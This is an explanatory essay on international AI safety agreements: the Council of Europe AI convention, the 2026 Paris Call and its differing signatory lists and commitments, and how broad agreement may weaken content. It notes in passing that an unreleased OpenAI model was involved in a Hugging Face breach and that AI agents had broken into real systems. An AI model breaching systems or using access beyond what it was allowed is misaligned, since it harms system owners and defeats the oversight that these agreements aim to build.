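The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It is the first AI treaty meant to be legally binding, and countries outside Europe can join. By July 2025, its signatories included the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and the United States.

A state that signs a treaty normally isn't bound by it until it ratifies it, and the Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect only after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. Signatures are therefore a better measure of interest in the convention than of its legal force.

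The convention requires parties to assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party can apply the convention's duties to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". The convention excludes national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. This freedom probably helped attract the United States, but it also means that two parties could treat the same developer very differently and both comply.

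Switzerland's planned bill to implement the convention will test what the treaty adds. If the bill creates new duties for Swiss companies, the convention will have changed the law of a country that had resisted the EU's model.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting, partly by video, that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The official copies differ slightly on who signed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

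The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil-society signatories, including Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation LawZero. According to the Canadian page, the statement is open to new endorsements and the list is changing, which probably explains why the three states are missing.

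The commitments differ in how much they ask of the people who made them. The table sorts the main ones using the Government.nl text.

| Commitment | How hard is it to keep without a penalty? |
| --- | --- |
| Publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and create a shared public repository | Fairly easy once there is a format, though developers may call bad results sensitive |
| Align how everyone classifies incidents | Easy, since everyone gains from the same categories |
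| Share information on serious incidents quickly | Harder, because a report can embarrass a company |
| Support independent evaluation of models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Hard, but the wording leaves plenty of room to refuse |
| Build mechanisms to shut models down, including in training and internal use | Partly in the developer's own interest, but expensive to use |
| Comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Depends on whether the authority has set any |

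The shutdown commitment goes further than many product rules because it covers unreleased models. The OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face breach was one of these. The commitment to comply with national standards would require nothing of a developer in a country without any. The signatories promise only to explore whether an international "cooperation mechanism" would help.

The United States didn't sign the Paris Call, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that China, Google and Meta hadn't signed either. Of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris Call. The EU didn't sign it, though three of its member states did.

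The signatories argue that models cross borders and that no single state or company can manage all the risks. Comparable tests would help countries that can't run their own, and early warnings could stop an incident from spreading. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the French presidency presented the Call as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. Companies had already made joint commitments in Seoul, so the main change seems to be that they and governments signed the same text.

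The signatories also hope to build on it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. Her position is consistent with harmonising tests but letting each country decide how to act on the results.

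Critics mostly object to the lack of enforcement. Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks enforcement power. The Call also contains no shared limits on acceptable risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he didn't object to the content, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". BetaKit adds that the Call's effect is unclear without the United States and China.

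Martin-Bariteau is probably right about outside testing and shutdowns, which may require a developer to give up money or time when a competitor is close behind. The companies' uneven record on their White House pledges supports him. His objection goes too far when applied to incident categories and report formats, which companies and governments can keep using because it suits them. Somebody still has to choose the format first, though, and the Call sets no date for that.

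### Does wider agreement mean weaker content?

When every participant has to agree, the least willing one can limit how strict the text is. Suppose five states would accept a strictness of at most 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. A text that all five sign can't be stricter than 2. Multiplying strictness by the number of signatories gives a rough measure of the text's total effect.

| Strictness | States that sign | Total effect |
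| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |

In this example, it is best to leave out the most reluctant state and keep the other four, but the answer changes if that state matters more than the others. If it is home to 80% of frontier developers, a text of strictness 2 that covers everyone has a weighted effect of 2, while a text of strictness 4 that leaves it out has a weighted effect of only 0.8 (20% of 4). Leaving out the United States creates roughly this problem. The Paris Call reduces it by letting companies sign without their government, but this only helps with companies that want to sign.

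Real agreements partly support the claim. The statement from the February 2025 Paris summit had about 60 signatories. They promised to "keep addressing" AI's risks to the integrity of information and to continue work on transparency, according to Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The columnist Parmy Olson thought the summit statement did almost nothing to make AI safer. The 2026 Paris Call has far fewer states and much more specific promises.

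But the broad Paris statement also lost signatories because it was weak. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Britain refused to sign, complaining that the statement lacked "practical clarity" and didn't address national security. Britain's name appears on the Dutch list for the narrower Call. At the Paris summit the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against over-regulation. Weakening a text may therefore attract one government and put off another.

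A statement from September 2026 seems to contradict the claim. Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 leaders endorsed, including those of Germany, Kenya and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that they asked for mandatory tests before deployment and for UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The statement is stronger than the Paris Call, and more than twice as many governments back it. However, most of the burden would fall on developers, and few of these leaders govern a country with a frontier developer, which makes expensive tests easier for them to demand.

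An agreement's strictness should be measured by what signatories promise to do themselves, beyond what they would have done anyway. *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them. High compliance with a very broad AI agreement might have the same explanation.

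A wide agreement can start weak and become stricter. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Three years later they agreed to phase them out, and every member of the UN eventually joined. The treaty could become stricter and still gain members because it restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid for poorer countries' costs. Its success therefore depended partly on compulsion. Companies had also found substitutes for the chemicals, whereas a developer with a dangerous AI model has no obvious alternative to delaying it.

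Five or six hand-picked documents can't settle how harmonisation affects the uptake of AI safety standards. They cover different subjects, and governments wrote the two most recent ones after AI agents had broken into real systems, which may have made those governments willing to promise more.

### Evidence that harmonisation changed conduct

Researchers could begin with the promises in the Paris Call that outsiders can check. By November 2027 there should at least be a standard format and a repository with results in it. Researchers should look for unfavourable results in particular. If ten developers have published 200 test results and none shows a serious weakness, the format has probably affected their reporting more than the safety of their models.

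Researchers would learn more by comparing the signatories with companies that didn't sign. They could record which tests each developer ran in the year before the Call and the year after, then see whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft added more than Google and Meta did. The signatories may already have been more interested in safety, so the change in testing matters more than the level. Researchers should also track a practice that the Call doesn't mention, such as paying for copyrighted training data. If the signatories improved just as much on that, something other than the Call was probably responsible for the added tests.

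The number of incident reports could rise because reporting has improved or because there are more accidents, so researchers need a second source to tell which. They could collect incidents from victims, journalists and court records, then work out what share the developer had already reported through the common system. A rising share would be good evidence that reporting had improved.

The clearest sign that the institutes' network had affected uptake would be that one institute stopped repeating another's test. If Japan accepted a British result and a developer then delayed its release in Japan, harmonisation would have changed a decision. Researchers would still want to know what the developer would have done if Japan had not accepted the result, and only the developer's internal records from before and after Japan's decision could show that.
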